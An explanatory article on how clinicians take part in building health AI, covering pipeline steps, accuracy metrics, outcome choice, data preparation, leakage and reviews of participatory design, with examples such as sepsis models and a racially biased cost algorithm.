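# Clinician involvement in building health AI: data, models, explanations and trust

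## Who takes part in building a clinical model, and how

A clinical prediction model is a formula or learned program that uses facts about a patient to estimate a risk or make a diagnosis. Hospitals have models that forecast complications after surgery, look for fractures on X-rays and estimate how urgently a patient with sepsis needs intensive care. Data scientists usually do the technical work, but clinicians must act on the results. Clinicians are doctors, nurses, therapists, pharmacists and anyone else who treats or cares for patients as a profession. Their involvement in building a model ranges from an hour spent giving their opinion to, in a few cases, running the project.

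### One project from start to finish

Suppose a hospital wants an earlier warning when a patient on an ordinary ward is getting worse. The hospital and its figures are fictional, but the steps for building an AI tool to do this are the usual ones. *Artificial intelligence tool development* (2025), a review for clinicians, describes them as a nine-step cycle, from finding a clinical problem that suits AI to monitoring the finished tool and improving the conditions around it. The whole sequence is commonly called the pipeline.

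The project starts when ward nurses complain that patients reach intensive care too late. Two data scientists, a ward doctor, a nurse and someone from the IT department form a team. They agree that the model should estimate, every hour, the chance that a patient will need intensive care within the next 12 hours.

Next they gather the records of past patients. Each record needs inputs, such as pulse, breathing rate and blood results, and a label, which is the right answer the hospital knows in hindsight, here "went to intensive care within 12 hours" or "did not". The data scientists then split the records in two. On the larger part, the training data, an algorithm adjusts the model until its estimates fit the labels as well as they can. The team sets the rest, the test data, aside until the end to see how the model does on patients who played no part in fitting it. All of a patient's records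 have to go in the same part, because they look alike and a model fitted to one could easily predict another. Many teams also set aside a third portion, the validation data, for comparing versions along the way. If they used the test data for this, they would end up picking whichever version happened to suit it, and the final score would be too high.

Suppose the test data cover 1,000 patients, 50 of whom went to intensive care. The model gives each patient a risk score, and the team picks a threshold above which the score triggers an alert. At that threshold, 135 patients trigger an alert, including 40 of the 50 who went to intensive care. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who trigger an alert, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition who don't trigger one, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts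 that are correct, here 40 of 135, or about 30%.

When 50 of 1,000 ward patients deteriorate, a model that catches 40 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950 may reasonably look decent to a data scientist. But a nurse who responds to all 135 alerts will find that about 70% are false alarms. False alarms outnumber correct alerts because so few ward patients deteriorate. A higher alert threshold would send the nurse to fewer bedsides, but the model would miss more of the 50.

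Developers often also report the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test data contain 47,500 such pairs (50 times 950), and an AUC of 0.9 means that the patient with the condition has the higher score in 42,750 of them. The AUC alone is not enough to work out how many alerts a ward will get.

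At this point the team has a working prediction model. Such models are often built into a clinical decision support system, which is software that gives clinicians advice about a particular patient. In this hospital, the system might show a coloured line on the ward screen or send a message to the nurse's phone with the risk and a suggested check. The team tries it on simulated cases, then on one ward, then perhaps in a trial across several. After launch, someone has to keep monitoring it, because a change in admission policy or a new laboratory machine can make the estimates less accurate without anyone noticing.

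### Users and experts

The team needs clinicians at almost all of these steps, both as future users and as subject experts. As future users, they know the work, such as whether the night nurse carries a phone, how the seven o'clock handover goes, and who may call intensive care without asking first. As subject experts, they know the disease and the records, such as which signs tend to come first and which chart entries reflect habit more than measurement.

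Clinicians who take part as users can tell the team whether the output makes sense at the bedside, what training they would need and whether an alert would change what they do. Those who take part as experts can identify which variables are worth including and which have little clinical use, help decide the reference answers for testing the model, and check its predictions for mistakes before it is used with patients. Published guidance on building these tools mostly treats clinicians as users, according to Evans, Bryant and colleagues (2026) in *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation*. A team that follows this guidance could easily leave out the experts' work.

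One person can be both the expert and the user, but a medical degree does not guarantee this. In *Response to: Looking for clinician involvement under the wrong lamp post*, a letter to a medical informatics journal, Schwartz, Moy and colleagues (2021) argue that a clinician who spends all working hours on research or leadership cannot offer what a practising user can. They also endorse a third role, for decision-makers. In the ward project, a professor of intensive care may be the expert and the night nurse the user, but neither has authority over what the IT department installs.

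### How much say each form gives

How clinicians are involved determines what they can change. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) drew on nine traditions of participation, from workplace design to participatory democracy, and arranged forms of involvement on a scale of power with four modes: consult, include, collaborate and own. People who are only consulted state their preferences. Those who are included debate options that others have prepared, collaborators help create the options, and owners run the process and decide its outcome. Delgado and colleagues do not claim that every project should aim for ownership.

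Work on health tools mostly uses two broader terms, consultation and co-design. In consultation, developers ask clinicians for their views but make the decisions themselves. In co-design, clinicians and developers make design decisions together over several rounds. The table applies the forms of involvement common in health projects to the ward warning, ordered from the least say for clinicians to the most.

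| Form | What clinicians do | What they can change | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview or survey | Describe where and when patients get worse unnoticed | The aim of the tool, if the team asks early; otherwise mostly details | Anything the team did not ask about |
| Labelling | Read old charts and mark who was really deteriorating | What the model learns to find | The labelling scheme and the use the team makes of it |
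| User testing | Work through sample cases on a prototype and think aloud | Screens, wording, the way the alert arrives | The problem, the data and usually the model |
| Repeated review rounds | Comment on each new version | Variables and thresholds too, because faults surface while the team can still fix them | The final word |
| Shared decisions (co-design) | Choose the outcome, the threshold and the alert route jointly with developers | Most of the design | Budget, deadline and often the choice to use AI at all |
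| Clinician-led building | Set the task, direct the work, accept or reject the result | Nearly everything | Gaps in the data, and technical errors they cannot see |

Labelling is hard to place on the scale because it gives clinicians almost no say, yet it alters the model more directly than any interview could, since the model learns from the labels. It can also give clinicians responsibility without influence. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation (Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026), recommends that clinicians who supply data for AI make sure the data are accurate and correctly labelled. It also calls the active involvement of transplant professionals and patients essential, so the society is asking for more than their labour.

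The value of an interview depends heavily on when it takes place. If the ward team interviews nurses before it has settled on intensive care as the outcome, the nurses may persuade it to choose a different one. If it interviews them a year later, they will mostly comment on the screen. *User-Centered Methods in Explainable AI Development for Hospital Clinical Decision Support* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 studies of hospital tools that give users some reason for their output. Most relied on interviews or focus groups, mainly with doctors. Only four involved clinicians both before the design began and at several points afterwards, and two of those four consulted just two clinicians in the early phase. Two people can spot an obvious mistake, but they can hardly represent a profession in which, as Van Dort and colleagues point out, junior and senior doctors use decision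 support differently.

Clinicians who wanted to lead the building of a model used to need programming skills or the money to hire programmers. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run software with little supervision, have made this less necessary. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype in which a clinician describes the desired tool in ordinary words and an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 builds it. The agent first turns the request into a structured specification, including which kind of error matters more, and the clinician can check it. It then writes a basic working model and tries to improve it over up to 30 rounds of at most half an hour each. It keeps a change only if the score on the validation data rises, and it never has access to the test data.

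Zhao and colleagues ran the prototype on 12 tasks and got competitive models. The most informative task was detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so a model trained on X-rays can score well by spotting the tube and ignoring the lung, which makes it useless for patients who haven't been treated yet. Clinicians know this about their images, and the agent built a better model when the request took it into account. The share of false alarms that fell on images with a drain dropped from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected by chance.

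The same task also shows why somebody has to read what the agent writes. The agent's guidance for users sets a threshold that favours specificity, with about 60% sensitivity and 84% specificity. The stated reason is that a missed pneumothorax does more harm than a false alarm, but that is a reason to favour sensitivity. A radiologist would probably catch this error on a careful reading, but a clinician in charge of the whole project has to catch every such error, including those in the code.

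Six clinicians also tried the system through a web page with ready-made sets of images. All six found the communication efficient and wanted extensive outside testing before anyone used such a model on patients. The group is too small to support much broader conclusions, and choosing from prepared data is much easier than starting from a hospital's own records.

### How often each form occurs

The most recent count for health care dates from October 2026. For *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rambach, Gleim and colleagues (2026) searched four databases covering medicine, nursing, psychology and computing for studies in which clinical staff took part in developing, piloting, introducing or evaluating AI-based decision support. The studies had to be published in English or German between 2012 and February 2026. They screened 4,318 records, read 64 papers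 in full and kept 37. Because few researchers call their work participatory, Rambach and colleagues also included studies that had only consulted clinicians, for instance through interviews or usability tests.

Even with that generous rule, only eight of the 37 studies used the terms co-design, co-creation or participatory design. Descriptions such as "user-centred" or "iterative" were more common. Studies with similar labels did quite different things.

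Rambach and colleagues list the studies that used each form of clinician involvement, which allows a rough tally, though one study can count under several forms. Of the 37 studies, 32 used interviews, focus groups or workshops. Eighteen did user testing, such as asking clinicians to think aloud while they work through a task, and 17 used repeated rounds of feedback. In six, clinicians helped to identify the variables for training the model. The choice of model and algorithm stayed mainly with the developers. Forms that gave clinicians more say were thus generally less common, though the tally does not measure how seriously any team took their input.

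Rambach and colleagues write in their summary that doctors took part in nearly all the studies; their detailed results cite 27. Nurses took part in 16 and therapists in five, while pharmacists and radiographers appear only occasionally. This is partly because teams tended to recruit the profession that would use the tool, and most of the tools were for doctors. Leaving out nurses would still be a serious gap for a tool like the ward warning, since they do most of the monitoring on a ward. Rambach and colleagues warn that when nurses are absent, their observations may be missing from the variables and the labels as well as from the screen.

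An earlier systematic review of work published from 2015 to 2021 found a similar pattern. It included 24 studies in which designers reported on their own working clinical tool. In five, the designers sought clinicians' input throughout the design, meaning three or more times, and in another seven they sought it at least twice. The remaining twelve reported feedback only after the design was complete. The two reviews used different inclusion criteria, so comparing them can't establish a trend, but sustained involvement was not the norm in either.

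Participation in AI projects also appears limited outside health care. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 AI projects from many fields that their creators described as participatory. All of them let participants shape the user interface, and eight let them influence the model itself, through its type, input variables, training objective or decision thresholds. Only 18 project teams met with the same participants more than once. None of the projects let participants decide against using AI, though this is partly because the researchers had selected only AI projects.

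These reviews describe projects whose teams involved someone and reported it. Clinicians who receive a finished product are a different group. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* (2026), an interview study in cancer care, one participant met regularly with a company's product developers, but most reported little opportunity to influence the design of the tools they used. Their involvement ranged from none to giving feedback on a demonstration or on a system their institution was already validating or using.

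All of these figures depend on what researchers reported, which was little. Van Dort and colleagues could not clearly tell how clinicians had been recruited in five of the 11 studies they reviewed. When a paper did not mention part of the process, Rambach and colleagues recorded it as "not reported" rather than assuming it had not happened.

Schwartz and colleagues reviewed clinician involvement in predictive tools for hospitals. Mark Sendak and colleagues objected that the review overlooked the working relationships between data scientists and the clinicians who co-write their papers. Schwartz and colleagues conceded that they should have called involvement "not widely reported" rather than "not widely practised", but maintained that each paper should state what its clinicians did. That seems right, because a clinician listed as an author may have chosen the outcome, labelled 500 charts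 or approved the final draft. Rambach and colleagues could not tell who had held the power to decide in most of the 37 papers they reviewed, because those papers gave too little detail.

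## Choosing the clinical problem and the outcome to predict

The fictional ward team agreed almost immediately to predict intensive care within 12 hours. Real teams should take longer to choose an outcome, because a model can predict the wrong one very accurately, and better data or algorithms will not make that model useful.

### Questions to settle before anyone opens the data

*Do no harm*, a guide to machine learning in health care (Wiens, Saria and colleagues, 2019), observes that many machine learning researchers work on whatever questions already have labelled data, without asking whether the answers matter clinically. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) recommends starting instead with a conversation among key stakeholders about the tool's goals, its risks and what would count as success.

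In the ward project, that conversation should establish which decision the warning would change. A risk score helps a patient only if someone acts on it, perhaps by checking the pulse every hour instead of every four. The team also needs to know who would act. A nurse can check a patient more often without asking anyone but usually cannot prescribe antibiotics, so an alert meant to speed up antibiotics has to reach a doctor. The action determines how early the warning must come. If intensive care needs three hours to free a bed, an alert one hour ahead is too late. The team must also ask what the staff already know, because an alert doesn't help a nurse who has just called the doctor about that patient.

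Clinicians are the obvious people to answer these questions, and they may also suggest a different problem. Lu, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Deploying clinical machine learning?*, interviewed seven people with experience building commercial tools, including a radiologist and a neurologist. They concluded that researchers who focus on predicting critical illness may overlook less ambitious tools that clinicians would value more, such as software that saves them from outlining structures on scans by hand. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they argue that a tool should find the cases clinicians have missed, while there is still time to treat them.

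Even a well-chosen problem leaves several possible outcomes to predict. In *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of how data scientists construct the outcomes their models predict, participants working in health care imagined an emergency department triage model that would identify patients with high "medical acuity", roughly how urgently ill they are. Hospital records have no column for acuity, so the exercise offered five outcomes in its place: admission to hospital, a return to the emergency department within three days, death in hospital, a 12-hour stay, and admission to intensive care within 12 hours.

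Each of these outcomes would pick out different patients, for reasons an emergency nurse could explain in a few minutes. A long stay may only mean that no inpatient bed was free, and a return within three days may reflect a hasty discharge. Intensive care admission is probably the closest measure of urgency, but it misses patients who avoided intensive care because they were treated promptly.

### How a children's hospital screens its projects

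The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto launched a programme in 2023 to build and run prediction models using its patient records. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the programme selects projects. Each proposal needs a clinical champion, meaning a clinician who will put time into the project and make sure colleagues are willing to use the predictions. It also needs a steering group drawn from several professions. The outcome must be important, fairly common and measurable in the records, and the records must plausibly contain information that predicts it. Knowing a patient's risk must change care in a way likely to help patients or save resources, and the department must be able to adopt a new way of working.

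At first, the programme asked clinicians to describe their proposals on a standard form, but they often had too little experience of machine learning to give answers the programme could evaluate. Now a clinical data scientist meets the likely users and they fill in the form together.

A nurse might write "predict vomiting" on a form without realising that the data scientist needs to know which children the prediction covers, over how many hours, and at what time of day it should arrive. In a meeting, the data scientist can ask for these details. Yan and colleagues report their own experience. They did not compare projects chosen by form with projects chosen in meetings, and they give no results from the finished tools.

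Vomiting was one of the problems that met the criteria. Children having cancer treatment dread it, and hospitals often fail to follow the guidelines for preventing it. In one project, the programme notifies pharmacists of inpatients at high risk. The planned response is to bring those children's anti-sickness drugs into line with the guidelines.

### Predicting what the staff already know

A popular machine learning benchmark is to predict which intensive care patients will die in hospital, using data from their first 48 hours in the unit. Models have achieved AUCs approaching 0.9. But as Wiens and colleagues point out, a model may do well by detecting signs of end-of-life care in the records. When a team has stopped trying to cure a patient, an alert about a high risk of death is correct but gives the team no new information. Almost any intensive care nurse could have spotted this problem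 by asking who would receive the alert.

The Toronto programme nearly made a similar mistake in a project to predict which heart patients in hospital would die or receive a transplant. While exploring the data, the team realised that every transplant patient had first been on the waiting list, so staff would already know who was likely to get one. The team changed the outcome to death or joining the waiting list. A cardiologist could have pointed this out before anyone extracted the data.

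Sepsis is harder, because clinicians' knowledge enters the records gradually. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood test, and the model can use the order as a clue. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial tool from a large supplier of hospital record software. Its AUC was 0.62 on all predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Without the predictions made after the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The study covered 77,000 adults in hospital, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

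In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should test a model at the stage of care where staff will use it. For a tool meant to warn clinicians before they suspect anything, that means counting only predictions made before a recorded sign of suspicion, such as a test order. Clinicians can say which orders signal suspicion and which are routine, but measuring how much the model depends on those orders requires an analysis like Kamran's.

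A newer version of the Epic model does much better on this test. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 at four US health systems. The AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. But a doctor may have been worried for some time before ordering anything.

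### Predicting something no one can act on

An outcome can also come too late to guide the decision it is meant to inform. Many sepsis models learn to predict when a patient will meet the standard Sepsis-3 definition, which requires signs of organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) showed 153 clinicians at three medical centres descriptions based on eight real cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, the clinicians chose a time 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset.

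This gap is long compared with Wong's results. The updated Epic model's median warning came 1.9 to 10.3 hours before Sepsis-3 onset, depending on the health system, and less than seven hours before onset at two of the four. The comparison is rough, since people reading case descriptions in a survey may suspect sepsis sooner than they would on a busy ward. Still, a developer could have run this cheap survey of clinicians before choosing the outcome.

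Sometimes a prediction arrives in time, but there is no treatment to offer or nobody free to give it. Yan and colleagues cite a survey at two children's institutions in which one of the most important reasons for choosing a project was that patients at different levels of risk would receive different care. Clinicians can easily catch this problem if asked what they would do with the prediction.

### Predicting a convenient stand-in

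A well-known case of a badly chosen outcome is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for "high-risk care management", which offers extra nursing support and appointments to people with complex needs. Need is hard to measure, so the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care instead. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital with the patients' medical records.

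At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and around that threshold Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Less money is spent on Black patients because they have less access to care, so a model that predicts cost underestimates how ill they are. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues retrained the algorithm using data on patients' health, which cut the bias by 84%, according to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased* (2019).

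It is less clear that clinicians would have caught this bias. The hospital already referred patients above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who considered whether the programme would help. Yet Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms* reports Obermeyer later saying that no one had noticed the problem, including the manufacturer, the hospitals and the doctors. Each doctor saw one patient's score at a time, but the bias is only visible when someone compares many patients with the same score.

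Those doctors also became involved only after the developers had chosen the outcome. If the developers had asked them earlier whether cost was a fair measure of need, one of them might have mentioned seriously ill patients who seldom come in for care. Others might have approved of it, because sicker patients generally cost more. Obermeyer and colleagues thought the choice was reasonable on some level, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

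A safer approach is for clinicians to propose several outcomes and for data scientists to compare them. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tried this with total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions. A sample of 1,024 patients, half Black and half White, was enough to identify the least biased of the three.

### Outcomes that past care has changed

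Even a sound outcome can mislead if earlier treatment affected it. Suppose a team is building a model to predict admission to intensive care, and its records include 30 patients whom ward nurses saw getting worse and treated in time. Because these patients did not go to intensive care, the model learns that similar patients are at low risk. The team wanted to know the risk without extra treatment, but the model estimates the risk under the care patients received.

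The model estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome Y for patients with recorded characteristics X. The team wants E[Y(0) | X], where Y(0) is the outcome a patient would have had without the extra help. One remedy is to train the model only on patients who did not receive that help. This works if the data include enough untreated patients of every kind and if, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, who got help was unrelated to how they would have fared without it. Clinicians are well placed to judge the second condition, which fails if, for example, nurses stepped in because a patient "looked wrong" and never wrote that down.

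Clinicians who build models with coding agents cannot rely on the agent to notice the problem. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for several prediction tasks. One task, similar to the Obermeyer case, was to predict patients' costs so that a health system could choose whom to enrol in care management. When the request described the setting and the data but not the exact target, none of 180 responses from older models and only three of 150 from newer models correctly handled the effect of past enrolment. Another 60 of the newer models' responses mentioned the problem in the explanation but ignored it in the code.

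When the request explained in plain language how the programme affected patients and when staff would use the predictions, the newer models got it right 99% of the time and the older ones 57%. Zhang and Coston had another language model score the code against a rubric, without running it, and checked a sample of the scores by hand. They tested only this kind of mistake. But what made the difference was a description of the decision, which a clinician can supply without knowing any statistics.

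### How many alerts the staff can handle

The choice of problem also determines how common the condition is, which strongly affects how many false alarms a tool produces. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients (2%) have the condition, and the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It correctly flags 16 of the 20 and falsely flags 98 of the other 980. The positive predictive value is therefore 14% (16 of 114 alerts), and staff respond to about seven alerts for every case detected. The ward warning had the same sensitivity and specificity but produced only three or four alerts per detected case, because 5% of its patients deteriorated.

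If the 1,000 patients are one week's admissions, staff will receive about 16 alerts a day. At ten minutes each, that is nearly three hours of work. The data cannot show whether this is manageable, because that depends on things the staff know, such as whether the check is a glance at the chart or a blood test, and whether the alerts tend to come at night, when two nurses cover the ward. It also depends on the harm from a missed case. Seven alerts per case may be acceptable for sepsis but too many for a condition the morning round would pick up anyway.

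Moving the threshold changes the load. The table uses invented figures for the same model at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases found, of 20 | False alerts | Positive predictive value | Alerts per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 95% | 12 | 49 | 20% | 5 |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 16 | 98 | 14% | 7 |
| Low | 95% | 75% | 19 | 245 | 7% | 14 |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one finds three more patients but adds 150 alerts, or 50 for each extra patient. The low threshold's average of 14 alerts per case doesn't show this increase, so a team choosing a threshold should look at both numbers. Wiens and colleagues suggest also counting how many patients a model must flag for one to benefit. If early treatment helps one in five of the patients correctly identified, the middle threshold produces about 36 alerts for each patient helped.

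In Toronto, the data scientists show the clinical team the expected number of alerts at several thresholds, and the clinicians choose a threshold. Yan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model that predicts the risk of death and prompts a palliative care consultation. If specialists are scarce, the team might accept about seven alerts a month and miss many patients. It might accept about 49 a month if the patients' own doctors first check who needs a consultation. That gives those doctors more work, so they should have a say in the decision.

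These calculations count each patient once, but many systems recalculate the risk throughout a stay. The updated Epic model does so every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues found that at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis, or roughly four to eight flagged patients per case. If every score above the threshold triggered an alert, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the total substantially but did not make the remaining alerts much more accurate. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also differed between hospitals: on the model's scale of 0 to 100, it was 14 at one health system and 37 at another.

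## Preparing the data with clinicians

Once the ward team has chosen an outcome, it has to turn years of hospital records into a table that an algorithm can learn from. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, cite an estimate that this takes a whole team up to three months. Programmers do most of the work, but many of the decisions depend on medical knowledge or on how a particular ward fills in its charts. In 19 of the 37 projects that Rambach and colleagues reviewed, clinicians helped to judge the data, for instance by flagging unreliable entries or faulty labels. Few of those projects treated data quality as a separate topic, and published guidance includes little about how clinicians should contribute to it.

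### Which patients to include

The patients whose records a team uses are its cohort. For the ward warning, a palliative care nurse might point out that a cohort of all adults on ordinary wards includes some dying patients who have agreed with their doctors not to go to intensive care. Like the patients whom nurses treated in time, these patients get worse without going to intensive care, so the model would learn too low a risk from them. The team can leave them out, as long as the agreement was already on record at the time of the prediction.

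Even a clear definition can miss patients. Albu and colleagues give the example of a hospital that records catheters in a standard form, except in the kidney department, which has its own form for dialysis catheters. A menu entry may also change from "CVC" to "central venous catheter" halfway through the study period. A search that covers only one form or one wording misses some patients, and a data scientist who sees only the results can't tell that they are missing. Albu and colleagues therefore suggest extracting every admission, if the ethics approval allows it, and then choosing the cohort with clinicians and the engineers who know the database.

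They also warn against selecting patients using information that won't be available when the model is used. For example, a team building a model for heart patients might select them by discharge diagnosis, but patients don't have one on the day of admission, when the model has to start predicting. The team could instead select patients by reason for admission, or start predicting only when a patient arrives on the cardiology ward.

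Another common rule is to keep only patients with enough data. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Anaesthetists grade patients' health by ASA class, where class 1 means healthy and class 4 means life-threatening disease. Class 4 patients had about five times as many days with laboratory results as class 1 patients, and nearly seven times as many days with medication orders. Requiring plenty of results therefore selects sicker people, and a model built on their data may fit the healthier patients on a ward badly.

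### Which codes define a condition

Teams often identify a disease by its ICD codes, the standard diagnosis codes that hospitals use mainly for billing. One disease usually has several codes, so someone with clinical knowledge has to decide which ones to include. That person also needs to know local coding habits. According to Albu and colleagues, coders may record too many or too few conditions, and a code sometimes stands for a diagnosis that doctors considered and then ruled out.

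When a blood test defines a condition, a team can check its list of diagnosis codes against laboratory results. *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* describes such a check for seven conditions, including low sodium and acute kidney injury, in children in Toronto and in children and adults at Stanford. The researchers treated the laboratory result as correct and measured how well the codes matched it. Delirium has no blood test, and wards may assess it routinely after surgery but only occasionally in other patients. A missing entry could therefore mean that the patient was lucid or that nobody checked.

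### Which records to filter out

Hospital databases contain errors that models should not learn from. In MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from Boston, the highest heart rate is 9,999,999 beats per minute. Subedar, Campbell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Model* that filtering, which may look like routine cleaning, can change the problem that a model solves.

The researchers took seven vital signs from the first 24 hours of each admission and summarised them by the hour, which gave every patient a grid of 168 cells. They trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, on these grids to predict whether a patient would spend more than three days in intensive care and whether they would die in hospital. They then applied eleven filters separately, retrained the model each time and compared it with a model trained on unfiltered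 data.

| Filter | What it removes or changes |
|---|---|
| Impossible values (seven filters, one per vital sign) | Deletes single readings, such as a heart rate below 1 or above 600 |
| Gap filling | Estimates a missing hourly value from the three nearest readings |
| Long missing segment | Drops the whole record if one vital sign is missing or zero for at least 10 hours in a row |
| Long gap | Drops the whole record if all seven are missing or zero for at least two hours in a row |
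| High invalid data | Drops the whole record if at least 10% of the cells are missing or zero |

The heart rate filter deleted only 507 of roughly 1.16 million entries. The median stayed at 86, while the standard deviation, a measure of spread, fell from about 9,300 to 24. Subedar and colleagues also applied all seven impossible-value filters together, which made predictions of long stays slightly less accurate. They would still use the combined filter, because a hospital model should not depend on readings that no living body can produce.

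Filters that drop whole records did more damage. With the 10% rule, average heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level rose among patients who died and fell among those who survived. The paper reports in one passage that all three of these filters made mortality prediction much worse, but in another that the 10% rule made it somewhat better by artificially separating the two groups. The rule's effect on prediction is therefore unclear, but it clearly changed which patients the model learned from. Patients with gaps in their monitoring may have been in the operating theatre or the scanner, and Subedar and colleagues think the gaps probably accompany more severe illness.

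They propose a test for such changes. It uses the patients whom only one of the two models classified correctly to calculate how likely a difference this large would be by chance. If that probability is below 0.0001, they conclude that the filter has changed the problem. This seems too strict. With tens of thousands of patients, even a sensible correction can produce a tiny probability, and the test doesn't assess whether the reason for the correction was medically sound.

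Subedar and colleagues did not test whether clinicians would have chosen better filters, but some of their rules show where a clinician might object. Albu and colleagues point out that a heart rate of zero between normal readings in intensive care can mean that staff resuscitated the patient. Other zeros in a database can mark dummy admissions. The filter in the table deletes both. It also accepts any temperature from 21 to 50 °C, so it would keep a reading of 32 °C from a slipped bladder catheter, although that temperature is believable only if staff were cooling the patient on purpose. Albu and colleagues add that a program must be able to repeat any correction on live data using only earlier readings. If people correct the training records by hand, the model will be trained on cleaner data than it receives on the ward.

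### What a missing test means

Every patient on the fictional ward has a pulse reading, but doctors order a lactate test only when they are worried. A missing lactate result usually means that no one thought the test was necessary, but it could also mean that a technician forgot to enter the result. A data scientist cannot tell which happened from the table alone.

Missing values are usually imputed, meaning filled in with an estimate such as the average of the other patients. This is reasonable for forgotten entries. But *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* explains that how frequently staff measure something often depends on how abnormal they expect it to be. If a doctor didn't order a lactate test because the patient looked well, filling in the average makes that patient seem sicker than the doctor thought.

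In *Comparing conventional and Bayesian workflows for clinical outcome prediction modelling*, a team predicting severe COVID-19 asked its clinical co-authors about missing test results. They said that leaving out a test is almost always a clinical decision, so the team gave up imputation and entered "Test not taken" as a separate value. That value is still ambiguous, because doctors order few tests for patients who are doing well and also for some who are dying. A clinician might suggest adding a column for palliative care to tell these two groups apart.

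*Preserving Informative Presence* reports that, for an early warning score, assuming unmeasured values were normal worked better than filling in averages or using a more elaborate method that estimates each missing value from the patient's other data. Adding whether staff had ordered laboratory tests, but not the results, to a model that used only age and five vital signs raised its AUC from 0.831 to 0.849.

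Clinicians should be cautious about that gain, because the model may only be picking up what the staff already suspect, as in Kamran's study of sepsis alerts. The signal is also lost if the hospital starts taking a standard set of blood tests from everyone on admission, since an order for those tests no longer reflects a clinician's suspicion. Clinicians can warn the team when such a routine changes.

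Clinicians treating a patient handle missing values in yet another way. Stempfle, James and colleagues (2024), in *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning*, surveyed staff at French trauma centres about predicting haemorrhagic shock, a dangerous loss of blood. When the survey offered the average haemoglobin in place of a patient's missing value, almost all of the 23 who answered said it did not help. One wrote: "I don't see the relevance of giving him an average value." In their own practice, some assume the worst, though one warned that this wastes resources, and another would look at a different test. The group is small, and the questions were about judging a single patient, not preparing training data. But a model in use has to fill in missing values as it did in training, so if averages were used in training, clinicians will see predictions that rest on them. One respondent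 asked that the screen at least mark filled-in values and show how uncertain they are.

### Entries made after the event

Data leakage occurs when the training data contain information that would not yet exist when the model makes its prediction. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed how much leakage can inflate a model's measured performance. They predicted death in hospital from diagnosis codes alone, in a database of 422,534 admissions. Their three models reached AUCs of 0.971 to 0.976, better than published models that also used the rest of the patient's record.

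The diagnosis codes included brain death, cardiac arrest and palliative care, and coders finalise them only after the patient has left hospital or died. Brain death is an obvious source of leakage, but others are harder to spot. One of the models also relied on the code for "superficial injury to the cornea". Ramadan and colleagues suspect that staff record such minor problems mainly when a patient is stable. They also reviewed 92 published studies that used this database or its predecessor to predict an outcome within the same hospital stay. Of these, 37 had used the diagnosis codes from that stay, although the documentation of both databases warns against it. Leakage also occurred in HACHI, a head-injury project.

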